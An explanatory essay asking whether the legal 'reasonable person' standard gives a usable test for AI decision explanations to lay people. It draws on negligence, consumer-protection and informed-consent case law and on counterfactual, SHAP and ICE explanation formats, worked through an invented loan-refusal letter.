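# Does the "reasonable person" standard give a usable test for AI explanations given to lay people?

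## The reasonable person, and what it means to explain an AI decision

The reasonable person is a hypothetical figure of ordinary prudence against whom courts measure real people's conduct. The standard belongs to the common law, the family of legal systems descended from English law, including those of the United States, Canada and Australia. Courts mostly apply it to someone who has done harm, comparing what that person did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. They also apply it to people who receive information. When a patient or customer complains about a warning or disclosure, the judge or jury often has to decide what a reasonable person would have understood from it. This version of the figure can be called the reasonable recipient.

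Banks, employers and public bodies use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about people, and some explain those decisions. Most recipients are lay people, meaning they have no technical training. An accurate explanation can still mislead them about why the decision went against them or what to do next, so there needs to be a test of whether an explanation is adequate. The "reasonable recipient" standard is an obvious candidate because courts have long judged how specialists communicate with lay people. Whether it fits depends on how the legal test works and what AI explanations contain.

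### The four parts of a negligence claim

The reasonable person matters most in negligence law, which lets one person sue another for careless injury even if they have no contract. The plaintiff, the person who sues, must prove four things, which the Supreme Court of Canada listed in *Mustapha v Culligan* (2008), as reproduced on UBC Wiki: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the defendant's behaviour breached the standard of care, the plaintiff sustained damage, and the breach caused that damage "in fact and in law". Causation in fact means roughly that the harm would not have happened without the breach. Causation in law excludes harm that is too remote a consequence of the breach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, the plaintiff need only show that each element is more probable than not, a much lower standard than the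 criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt".

A plaintiff must prove all four elements of negligence to win. Mustapha sued Culligan over flies in water it had supplied. York University's *No one cares if you have flies in your drink* (2008), a note on the case, records that the court found a duty (manufacturers owe one to consumers), a breach (the company did not take reasonable care to keep the water uncontaminated) and damage. The claim failed because Mustapha did not prove causation.

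In a negligence claim, courts use the reasonable person standard to decide whether the defendant breached a duty. An explanation of an AI decision could fall below that standard without making its provider (the bank, employer or public body that gives it and answers for it) liable, either because the provider had no duty to explain or because the recipient would have acted the same way with a better explanation. A test for adequate explanations therefore settles at most one element of a claim.

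According to *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, a student outline of American law from Lewis & Clark Law School, the judge alone decides whether a duty exists and what standard applies. The default standard is how a reasonable and prudent person would act in the same or similar circumstances. The trier of fact, usually a jury in the United States and a judge sitting alone in most other common law countries, decides whether the defendant met that standard.

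### A hayrick and two tugs

The classic statement of the standard comes from *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English case about a hayrick. Menlove had stacked hay near the edge of his land in such a state that people discussed whether it would catch fire. He received repeated warnings over five weeks. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he answered that "he would chance it". He made a sort of chimney through the hay as a precaution, but the rick still caught fire, perhaps because of the chimney. The fire spread to his own barn and stables and then to Vaughan's cottages.

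The trial judge, Patteson, told the jury that Menlove had to proceed with the caution of a prudent man, and the jury found against him. Menlove sought a new trial. His counsel, R. V. Richards, argued that ordinary prudence was too uncertain a criterion, and that the jury should have considered only whether Menlove had honestly acted to the best of his own judgment. Richards could cite Patteson himself, who had said in an earlier case about bills of exchange that he had never understood a test that turned on what would make a prudent man suspicious.

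On appeal, Chief Justice Tindal answered the charge of vagueness by holding that individual judgment was the vaguer standard, as variable as the length of each person's foot. He held that the law required "caution such as a man of ordinary prudence would observe", though whether such a man is typical or ideal is still disputed. Tindal also dismissed the concern that the rule was difficult to apply, replying that juries had always managed. But the fact that juries return verdicts is no evidence that two juries would reach the same verdict on the same facts, and Tindal offered no other evidence.

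Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, argued in *The Common Law* (1881, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that a defendant's sincere belief in his own prudence does not help him, because the jurors have to decide whether they think he was prudent. His practical reason was that a clumsy man's accidents trouble his neighbours as much as a careless man's do. By the same reasoning, a bank's sincere belief that its letters are clear does not help the bank.

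It is harder to decide how much the defendant should have foreseen. In *Blyth v Birmingham* (1856), a water company blamed a severe frost for pushing out one of its fire plugs. One of the judges, Alderson, asked whether any man could have foreseen the accident, and the plaintiff's counsel answered that "a scientific man" could have. The company won. The case is difficult to apply to a bank that buys its model from a supplier. The bank may employ no scientist, but anyone who has read the research on AI explanations could predict some of the ways customers will misread the bank's explanations.

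Defendants often answer that they did what everyone in their trade does. The usual authority against this argument is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York when a gale rose, and each lost a barge off the New Jersey coast. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater at least partly because of the morning forecast. The two tugs missed the forecasts because the only radio receivers aboard were their masters' own, and these were out of order. Only one line of coastal carriers supplied its tugs with receivers.

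Judge Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeals court, still held the tugs liable. He wrote that reasonable prudence is in most cases common prudence, "but strictly it is never its measure", because a whole trade may have been too slow to adopt new devices. Courts therefore have the final say on what prudence requires. Hand noted that the case did not need a remark this broad, since there was no custom about receiving sets, which some tugs had and others did not.

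Under Hand's principle, a lender cannot defend a misleading letter just by showing that other lenders send the same one. Common practice would count as evidence, but a court could still find the whole industry lax. Hand had unusually good evidence of what prudence required, because the masters of the tows that took shelter had faced the same weather and made their choice before any lawsuit began. A dispute over the wording of a letter will seldom offer evidence that clear.

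### Conduct and understanding

A complaint about an explanation raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the provider acted reasonably in writing and sending it. The second is what a reasonable recipient would have understood from it.

The hayrick and tug cases concern conduct. Contract law has better models for judging understanding, because courts hold people to the reasonable meaning of their words, whatever they privately intended. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) collects several. In a 1907 American case, an employee named Embry told the president of his company that he would quit unless he got a contract for the next year. The president told him to go ahead and not to worry, but later said he had never meant to renew the contract. The court sided with Embry because a reasonable person would have taken the words as a renewal. In 2000, a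 teenager who had sued for a Harrier jet on the basis of a Pepsi commercial about reward points lost on the same reasoning. The court concluded that no reasonable viewer would have taken the commercial as an offer.

The care a bank takes over an explanation does not determine whether readers understand it. A bank might draft a letter carefully and test it on customers, and readers might still misunderstand it in a way nobody could have predicted. Another bank might paste in a software package's output without thought and happen to produce a letter that readers understand. In a negligence claim, breach depends on the bank's conduct, and the recipient's likely understanding matters because a reasonable provider writes for the people who will read the explanation. A statute that demands a clear explanation could instead make the recipient's understanding decisive, however careful the drafting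 was.

Sometimes a reasonable person could understand the same words in two ways. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), also among Rane's examples, two parties agreed on a cargo of cotton from a ship called *Peerless*, but there were two ships with that name, and each party claimed to have meant a different one. The court found both readings equally reasonable and refused to enforce the contract. An explanation can also have two reasonable readings, one true and one false, but declaring that there was never an agreement wouldn't help someone who has spent two years acting on the false one.

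Rane proposes a third use for the standard, which is to judge the behaviour of AI systems as the court judged Menlove's. Rane wants researchers to make reasonable behaviour an explicit goal for their models, and to look at the kind of mistakes a model makes as well as the number, asking whether a person could understand the errors and work around them. But a model might decide loan applications reasonably while the bank explains the decisions badly, or the reverse, so a case for holding models to the standard does not by itself show that explanations should be judged by it.

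### What the bank tells a refused applicant

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines the explanation of a decision as a description, in terms a human can interpret, of how a decision-maker took particular inputs and reached a particular conclusion. A general brochure about a bank's scoring system would not qualify. The explanation should let the reader tell how far a given input influenced the result, so it has to answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, or why two similar-looking cases came out differently or two different ones the same.

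*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a bank's model uses age, yearly income and current account balance to decide on loans. The model rejects a 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000. The bank tells her that her balance is too low and suggests that she raise it to $14,000 before reapplying. She plans to increase her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, which would give her the missing $10,000 by age 34. Whether this plan would get her the loan depends on properties of the model that the bank has not told her about.

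The bank has given her a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the inputs that would have produced a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their definition, the model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned score *p′* if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is the smallest one that would produce the different score. Wachter and colleagues accept, though, that a choice of several counterfactuals may help a person more than the closest one, because some things are easier to change than others. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and they argued that none of this requires a company to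 reveal its model's internal logic.

A feature attribution gives every input a score for its contribution to one decision. SHAP, a common method, divides up the gap between this applicant's score and the average score:

f(x₀) = Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_d + E(f(X))

Here f(x₀) is the model's output for the applicant x₀, each Φ is the contribution of one of the *d* inputs, and E(f(X)) is the average output. If the average is 50 points and the applicant gets 31, her three contributions must add up to −19, perhaps −15 for the balance, −6 for income and +2 for age.

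An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how a model's score for one person changes as one input varies. To draw one for the applicant, the bank keeps her age and income fixed, varies the balance from zero to, say, $30,000, and plots the model's scores. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these plots as a refinement of graphs that average over everybody. In one of the paper's simulations, an input raised the outcome for about half of the cases and lowered it for the rest. The averaged line was nearly flat, as if the input made no difference, while the individual curves showed both effects.

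These formats are not interchangeable. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, compared them for an invented application to raise a credit card limit, and set out what a reader can correctly infer from each one alone:

| What the applicant wants to know | Feature attribution | Counterfactual explanation | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered most? | Yes | No | No |
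| Did the present value of an input help or hurt? | Yes | No | No |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | No | No | Yes |
| What change would reach the required score? | No | Yes | Yes |

The last "yes" for ICE curves applies to a change in one input. For changes to several inputs, adding the gains from their separate curves works only if the inputs do not interact inside the model, and one applicant's curves cannot show whether they do.

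A reader makes an out-of-scope inference when she draws a conclusion that the explanation does not support. If the bank tells the applicant that her balance is too low, she will probably make one by concluding that the balance was the main reason for the refusal. The counterfactual shows only that a larger balance would have changed the result, and a higher income might have changed it too.

### When a test is usable

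A court applies the reasonable person standard to one dispute, after the event, with whatever evidence the parties bring. A bank that sends out thousands of explanations needs more from a test than that. A test for AI explanations is usable if it meets four criteria:

1. Applying it means answering a definite question.
2. A provider can answer that question before releasing the explanation.
3. Assessors who have the same evidence tend to agree on the answer.
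4. Explanations that would mislead their recipients fail.

When Richards attacked the ordinary prudence standard in 1837, he treated definiteness and agreement as the same thing, but people who look at the same evidence can disagree about the answer to a definite question. The answer is also hard to know in advance, because the reasonable person test is a standard rather than a rule. Rane explains that lawyers would call a speed limit of 25 miles per hour a rule and a ban on excessive speed in bad weather a standard. Rules are often easier to apply, while standards cover circumstances that nobody thought to list. Since *The T.J. Hooper*, a provider cannot make itself safe from liability by copying its competitors, so it has to predict what a trier of fact will think later.

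A numerical threshold would help, such as a minimum share of readers who must understand the explanation correctly. Courts have resisted putting a number on the related standard of reasonable doubt. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), another of Rane's cases, a trial judge told the jury that proof beyond a reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. The Nevada Supreme Court reversed, calling the concept "inherently qualitative" and warning that a figure might lower the prosecution's burden. That concern is about protecting people accused of crimes, so it applies much less to a minimum comprehension rate for a bank's letters.

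Without the fourth criterion, the others would be easy to satisfy. For example, a rule that every explanation must have fewer than 200 words is definite, easy to check in advance and almost impossible to disagree about, but the bank's message to the applicant would pass whatever the bank's model does. The applicant cannot tell from the message whether her plan is sound, but the bank can check because it has access to the model. Günther and colleagues therefore want the provider to state what a reader may and may not conclude.

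## Whose understanding counts

Anyone who lists what a reader may and may not conclude from an explanation has to imagine that reader, and so does a court that judges the explanation later. Courts and regulators have developed several imaginary readers for product labels, advertisements, debt collection letters and prescription drugs. These readers differ in how much they know and how carefully they read.

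Two invented misreadings help show how the rules below differ. The bank's letter advised the refused applicant to raise her balance to $14,000. Suppose 30 of every 100 people who get such a letter take it as a promise that the bank will lend to them once they have the money, even if their age and income have changed by then. The counterfactual doesn't support that promise, because it holds every other input fixed. Suppose another 2 of every 100 think the $14,000 is a fee they owe the bank. Most of the rules don't concern loan refusals, so applying them to this letter is an analogy.

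### Four imaginary readers

Product liability law starts from the ordinary user's understanding. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, calls a product unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect, given the knowledge common in the community. A knife maker need not warn that knives cut, because buyers already know it. Most people also know what a bank balance is, but few know that a scoring model may treat a 34-year-old differently from a 32-year-old with the same finances. The bank would therefore have to explain the limit on its advice, as a manufacturer has to warn of a hidden danger.

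American advertising law once protected almost everybody, including "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous", in the words of a court of appeals quoted in the textbook chapter *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices deceptive business practices, assumed a more careful consumer in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), from which two commissioners dissented. Under that statement, the FTC asks whether a practice is likely to mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances".

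Under this policy, a bakery does not deceive anyone by selling "Danish pastry" made in America, even if a few customers believe that it all comes from Denmark. But an interpretation can be reasonable even if most people do not share it, and a practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers." The FTC does not specify how many people make up a significant minority. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The court in the *Peerless* case had no such rule for choosing between the two ships. Under the FTC's approach, the bank's letter would very probably fail because of the 30 readers who see a promise, while the two who see a fee look more like the few pastry customers.

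The FTC also adjusts its reasonable person to fit the audience. When a seller targets children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond, and it notes that dying people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. It judges prescription drug advertising to doctors by what doctors know. People who receive a loan refusal letter still want a loan, so they have a reason to read advice as a route to approval.

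US debt collection law assumes a less capable reader. Most federal appeals courts ask how the "least sophisticated consumer" would understand a collector's letter. The test is milder than its name suggests, because even this consumer has some basic knowledge of the world and reads with some care, as the court explained in *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993). The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, prefers "unsophisticated consumer", since the literally least sophisticated person could misread anything. If only three people in 100 see a promise in the letter, that may be too few for the significant minority the FTC looks for, but the letter could still fail under debt collection law, because an uninformed person reading with some care could take it that way. The reading of the two who see a fee would probably fail here too, since nothing in the letter mentions one.

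The European Union uses an "average consumer", who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has been developing this figure since 1979, according to *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025). In that case, an Italian bank gave customers a loan contract and, at the same time, an insurance contract covering risks unrelated to the loan. The Italian competition authority fined the bank €4.7 million because customers widely took the two for a single offer. An Italian court then asked the CJEU whether the average consumer should reflect research showing that people decide with limited attention and mental shortcuts.

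The CJEU kept its definition of the average consumer in the 2024 judgment but accepted that cognitive biases can impair that consumer's decisions. It still excluded the "very credulous or naïve" consumer. Courts must also find it "duly established" that a practice materially distorts behaviour in the specific situation, so a mere risk of bias is not enough. IPPT's *CJEU* (2025) summarises the ruling as finding that offering the loan and the insurance together was not always unfair, even if the presentation was likely to bias customers.

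The result in the EU is hard to predict on the invented figures. The bank's customers could point out that the CJEU expects less understanding in technical sectors, where a trader knows far more than its customers. The bank could answer that 70 of every 100 readers saw no promise, so the average consumer would not have seen one. That count would not settle the argument, because the test is objective and "not statistical", as quoted in *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the judgment. National courts use their own judgment, and Hinrichs and De Hert expect them to reach different conclusions.

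### When a specialist stands in between

Under the learned intermediary rule, which most American states follow, the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, and need not warn the patient. The doctor can understand a technical warning and weigh it against the needs of a patient she has examined, and she owes that patient her own explanation.

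The rule does not apply when nobody does this work. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a county clinic in Texas gave a baby an oral polio vaccine. She had read the manufacturer's warning, but the clinic's nurses did not normally pass it on to parents. The baby developed polio. The federal appeals court held the manufacturer liable because the company had reason to know that clinics would give the vaccine without a doctor making a decision about each child.

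A bank clerk who reads a refusal off a screen is in much the same position as that nurse. The clerk may know no more than the applicant about why the model refused her, and cannot change the result. A loan officer who can run the applicant's savings plan through the model, and overrule it, is closer to a prescribing doctor. So job titles are a poor guide to who counts as an intermediary.

A doctor who passes on an AI output is harder to classify. Suppose a system estimates a patient's risk of stroke and attaches a feature attribution. The doctor can judge whether the estimate fits the patient, but she may never have learned which conclusions an attribution supports. She would then be a learned intermediary for the medicine but a lay recipient of the explanation. The system's maker should be able to rely only on knowledge that doctors actually have.

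Such a chain may involve several explanations for different readers, as when a supplier explains its model to the bank and the bank explains the decision to the applicant. Debt collection law already separates readers like this. In *Evory v. RJM Acquisitions* (2007), the Seventh Circuit adopted the rule that a collector's letter to a debtor's lawyer is judged by whether it would deceive a competent lawyer. By the same logic, a technical report that satisfies the bank's analysts could be useless to the applicant, and the bank could not defend its letter to the applicant by pointing to the report.

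### Typical readers and sensible readers

"Ordinary", "average" and "reasonable" leave open whether the imaginary person is typical or exemplary. A reasonable reader could be one who understands what readers tend to understand (the descriptive view) or what they ought to understand (the normative view). If most applicants took the bank's letter as a promise, that reading would be reasonable on the descriptive view, but a normative theorist could reply that they should have noticed that the bank promised nothing.

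*How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) sets out objections to both the descriptive and the normative view of reasonableness. The legal scholar Peter Westen objects to the descriptive view because average people sometimes behave badly and have to answer for it. US Supreme Court Justice Stephen Breyer ridiculed the idea that a court should treat a 17-year-old suspect as the statistically average person, whom he described as a working, married, 35-year-old white woman with a high school degree. Tobia uses false advertising law to argue against the normative view. A purely normative "reasonable consumer" would win only when she *ought* to have been misled, which makes little sense.

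Tobia's point seems right for explanations. Careless driving injures other people, so the law has good reason to require more care than the typical driver takes. When a typical reader misunderstands an explanation, the harm falls mostly on that reader, and the provider was in the best position to prevent it. The standard still needs some normative element, because without one the two applicants who see a fee would also count.

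Tobia himself defends a hybrid view, on which reasonableness is partly what is common and partly what is good. He tested whether ordinary people think this way in three experiments on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks:

- In the first, 48 people gave a reasonable figure for 20 quantities, such as the calories a person eats in a day. Tobia compared their mean answers with the average and ideal figures that people had given in an earlier study. For 17 of the 20 quantities, the reasonable figure lay between the average and the ideal.
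- In the second, 59 people answered the same questions while imagining that they were jurors. The figure lay in between for 18 of the 20.
- In the third, 217 people considered 13 quantities closer to real legal disputes. Separate groups estimated the average, the ideal, the reasonable and the legally reasonable amount. Both kinds of reasonable figure lay in between for 11 of the 13. For example, participants put the average wait for a criminal trial at 17 weeks and the ideal at seven, and called ten weeks legally reasonable.

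Tobia also estimated how much each component mattered, using a formula of this form:

log R = a + b₁ log A + b₂ log I

Tobia modelled the mean "reasonable" figure for a quantity as a weighted sum of the mean "average" and "ideal" figures, plus a constant. If people meant "average" by "reasonable", only the weight on the average would matter, and if they meant "ideal", only the weight on the ideal would. In the second experiment the two weights were almost equal, at about 0.49 each. With the more realistic legal quantities, the group answering as jurors gave more weight to the ideal (0.65) than to the average (0.36). The gap was wider in the group without legal instructions (0.81 against 0.18), and that group's weight on the average was not statistically significant by Tobia's strict threshold.

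These results count against the purely descriptive view more clearly than against the normative one. They are also group means. If half the participants had answered with the average and half with the ideal, the mean would have fallen in between even though nobody held a hybrid view. Tobia also asked about amounts, such as weeks and interest rates, not about what a person would reasonably understand from a letter.

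What people actually do mattered more in other experiments. In four experiments by Jaeger (2021), lay judgments of reasonable behaviour consistently depended on how other people behaved, and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. In *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, Tobia (2026) reviews the recent research and still finds that it favours an intermediate standard over cost-benefit analysis or a demanding moral test.

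Three studies in Kneer's *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus* suggest that lay people's judgments of reasonableness also depend partly on how things turned out. A jury would hear about the bank's letter only after the applicant had saved for two years and been refused again. Her loss could make the letter look worse than it did on the day the bank sent it, and the verdict harder for the bank to predict.

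Some critics find the hybrid view too flexible to be useful. Tobia replies that the average and the ideal set limits on it, and that when both support the same judgment, so does the hybrid. The loan letter shows how wide those limits can be. A typical applicant might read it once and take it as a promise. An ideal applicant might call the bank, ask whether her plan would work, and learn that it would not. The hybrid reader is somewhere between the two, so a court could decide either that she would make the typical applicant's mistake or that she would avoid it.

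### The resemblance to the judge

Whoever applies the standard has to decide what kind of person the reasonable person is. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Mayo Moran's observation that the reasonable person often bears "a rather suspicious similarity to the judge". Arbel's example is the Pepsi case, in which Judge Wood had to decide alone how to interpret a commercial aimed at teenagers.

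Arbel also cites research that supports the charge. Simpson and colleagues (2020) found that people who judge someone else's harmful actions rely more on what they think they would have done than on the "reasonably prudent person". Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) described a false consensus bias in contract interpretation, in which people overestimate how many others share their reading. A jury brings more varied experience than a judge, but jurors can also project themselves onto the reader.

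Projection is probably only part of the explanation. The experiments in *How to make a reasonable person* (2026) suggest that people imagine the reasonable person by starting with the defendant and keeping the attributes they consider normal. If jurors imagined a reasonable recipient in the same way, they might give that recipient an applicant's poor English only if they considered it normal for a bank customer.

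The charge is serious for AI explanations because judges read difficult documents for a living. A judge may notice that "raise your balance to $14,000" does not address a change in income, and assume that other people would notice too. The obvious corrective is evidence from real readers. Where that costs too much, Arbel proposes simulating readers with language models.

### One reader for a varied public

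Even a judge without this bias could not choose a single reader to represent everyone who receives a bank's letters. Some applicants read Spanish better than English, some cannot work with percentages, and a blind applicant cannot see a printed ICE curve. Averaging across readers can hide these differences, as the averaged line hid differences in Goldstein's simulation.

Patel (2026) supports the objection in *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs* with interviews about crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot disengaged shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. The 26 interviewees included pedestrians, drivers, first responders, lawyers and AI developers. Patel concluded that whether an explanation is adequate depends mainly on the recipient's context and purpose. The interviews are better evidence of what different people want to know than of what they would misunderstand. A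 court could also account for much of the variation between roles by choosing a different reasonable reader for each one.

A Spanish consumer association sued 101 financial institutions over "floor clauses", which stopped variable mortgage rates from falling below a set level. Spain's Supreme Court doubted that one average consumer could represent so many kinds of borrower. The CJEU answered that courts need an average consumer because the public is so varied, according to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-450/22* (2024), a press release on the case. The CJEU added that this consumer's perception can change over time, for instance after a collapse in interest rates. But as Chambers' *The assessment of floor clauses in loan agreements* explains, neither a claimant's own knowledge nor the traits of particular categories of consumer change the standard.

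This is a good reason for a court to use one reader when it must rule on thousands of similar contracts at once, but it isn't evidence that the reader resembles the public. Davola (2025), in *Towards the "real" consumer*, notes that behavioural studies rarely find anyone who fits the EU's description. Unlike a court, a bank can also send different letters to different people.

Elsewhere the law adjusts for audiences that a provider can identify. The EU directive behind *Compass Banca* uses the average member of a vulnerable group as the standard when a trader could foresee that its practice would distort the behaviour of only that group. It lists infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability. *The emergence of the "average consumer"* describes an EU trademark case in which the relevant public was "the average English-speaking consumer" because the marks contained English words.

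American courts have disagreed about whether product warnings must accommodate people who read little or no English. In *Hubbard-Hall Chemical Co. v. Silverman* (1965), a pesticide killed two farm workers from Puerto Rico. The appeals court let the jury find the written label inadequate without a skull and crossbones, because the maker could foresee that some users would read little English. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a mother who read only Spanish gave her baby aspirin that carried a warning only in English. The company had advertised in Spanish, but the California Supreme Court did not require a Spanish label and left the matter to legislators and regulators.

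Courts are less generous to people whose own conduct is in question. They compare a person who has a physical disability with a reasonable person who has the same disability, but they make no such allowance for poor judgment, which did not excuse Menlove. Holmes justified this strictness by the trouble that such people cause their neighbours. His reason does not stop courts from making allowances for recipients, because an applicant who misreads a letter causes trouble mainly for herself.

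The reply that the law adjusts for known audiences therefore works well for language and sight, because a bank can ask applicants which language and format they need. It works badly for numeracy, because people who struggle with numbers rarely say so and are spread through every group the bank could define. A doctor talking to one patient can find out what matters to her, as British law has required since *Montgomery* (2015), but a bank sending thousands of letters usually cannot. For differences the bank cannot see, asking about a significant minority, as the FTC does, is more useful than asking about the average consumer, as the EU does, because a letter can leave that minority confused even when the typical reader understands it. The bank would have to include people with weak numeracy when it checks its letters, and it would still need to know how large a minority is significant.

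## What must be disclosed, and what its absence must have caused

Even when the bank knows who will read its letter, it has to decide what to put in it. Informed consent law has the most developed rules for choosing content. It requires a doctor to tell a patient enough about a proposed treatment for her to decide whether to have it. A patient who sues over a missing warning must also prove that the omission led to an injury. This requirement fits AI explanations much less well than the disclosure rule does.

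### What doctors disclose and what patients need

English courts long let the medical profession decide what patients should be told. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient had electroconvulsive therapy, which uses an electric current to cause a seizure. The staff neither gave him a relaxant drug nor restrained him, and he suffered fractures. Nobody had warned him of this risk, about one in 10,000. The judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what he had done, and the hospital won. Hand had refused to let tug owners use the custom of their trade as a defence, but *Bolam* protected a doctor even if only part of the profession agreed with him. Berz explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) that the courts later required the supporting opinion to have a logical basis.

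The classic American statement of the opposite view is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Canterbury, who was 19, had pain between his shoulder blades, and Dr Spence proposed an operation on his spine. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. Spence did not mention that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he lost the use of his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later.

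Spence testified that mentioning the risk would have been bad practice, because it might frighten patients away from surgery they needed. The trial judge ended the case before it reached the jury, and the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial. The court doubted that doctors had any shared custom about warnings, and feared that witnesses would present their personal opinions as one. It also reasoned that following even a real custom would let the profession decide for the patient. Instead of relying on custom, it required doctors to disclose material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would be likely to consider it significant in deciding whether to have the treatment. Doctors could leave out dangers most people already know about, such as infection.

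In *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that the particular patient would care about it, even if a reasonable patient would not. Whitaker had been nearly blind in one eye since childhood, and she asked anxiously about the dangers of surgery on it. The surgeon did not tell her of a risk of about one in 14,000 that the operation would damage her good eye. It did, and she lost almost all her sight.

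The UK Supreme Court adopted both versions in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was small and had diabetes, which made her likely to have a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not mention this risk because she thought grave harm to the baby was very unlikely and that women told about shoulder dystocia would ask for a caesarean section. Montgomery's son was stuck for 12 minutes with too little oxygen, and he has cerebral palsy.

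The Scottish courts had found no breach because they looked only at the chance of severe injury to the baby, which was about 0.2% for nerve damage in the arm and much lower for brain damage or death. The Supreme Court looked at the chance of dystocia itself, an emergency that is dangerous and frightening for the mother too. Counting dystocia as the risk, rather than nerve damage, made the figure about 50 times higher.

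The UK Supreme Court refused to reduce materiality to percentages, because it also depends on the alternatives and on what the treatment would mean for the patient. The judges admitted that dropping *Bolam* would make lawsuits harder to predict, but accepted this in order to protect patients. That unpredictability is a serious problem for a bank that wants to know in advance whether its letters are adequate.

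The court also criticised an older rule under which patients got fuller information only if they asked specific questions. Patients who know the least about a danger are the least able to ask about it. Similarly, the refused applicant cannot ask whether her age will matter at 34 unless she knows that the bank's advice assumes she will still be 32.

### Which alternatives the patient hears about

A patient needs to know about other treatments as well as risks, but the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) left doctors more control over which treatments they mention than over which risks. Neil McCulloch went into hospital twice with chest pains. His cardiologist had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, and McCulloch told her he was not in pain. She did not prescribe or mention anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen.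 He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home.

McCulloch's family argued that she should have told him about the drugs and let him choose. One expert testified that doctors usually prescribed them even to patients without pain, to reduce the fluid around the heart. Another saw no benefit without pain and thought the drugs might harm a patient with a history of stomach trouble.

The court held that the *Bolam* test still determines which alternative treatments are reasonable. In its example, a condition has ten possible treatments, and a doctor, supported by responsible medical opinion, considers four of them reasonable. She must tell the patient about those four and their material risks, but need not mention the other six, even if she knows that other responsible doctors consider them reasonable. The judges worried that a wider duty would overwhelm patients with information and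 require doctors both to describe treatments they thought unsuitable and to guess what a court would later decide.

*Disappointingly clinical*, a commentary on the judgment, calls it inconsistent with *Montgomery* and warns that it could undo much of that case's progress. The objection is strong because a patient cannot choose an option she never hears about. The court's best reply is that it takes medical skill to judge whether a drug suits a patient's condition, but not to judge how much a risk matters to her.

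The bank's letter offers one route to a loan, a higher balance. Its model may allow several others, such as a higher income or smaller increases in both income and balance. *McCulloch* is a poor guide to which of these the bank may leave out. The bank has no expertise in whether the applicant would find it easier to earn more or to save more, and a court could not consult the responsible opinion of a profession of explanation writers, because no such profession exists. The bank can sensibly exclude impossible changes, such as becoming younger, and near-duplicates. But the ruling also requires a doctor to disclose every reasonable alternative, not just the one she prefers, and this would count against the bank's letter.

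### When a doctor uses AI

Consent law applies most directly to AI in medicine, where the patient can still choose. Berz argues that English doctors need not explain how an AI system works, just as they need not explain how a drug acts on the body, but that patients are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment. The need to tell them is greater where the system largely replaces the doctor's judgement, makes up for a lack of expertise, or adds new risks because nobody can follow how it reaches its results.

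Berz thinks that if a hospital knows its system is less reliable for a certain group of patients, the doctor may have to tell a patient in that group, because the extra risk of misdiagnosis may be material under *Montgomery*. The doctor may not have to say anything if nobody has checked how the system performs for the group, since Berz ties the duty to a significant risk for the specific patient, not to uncertainty in the abstract.

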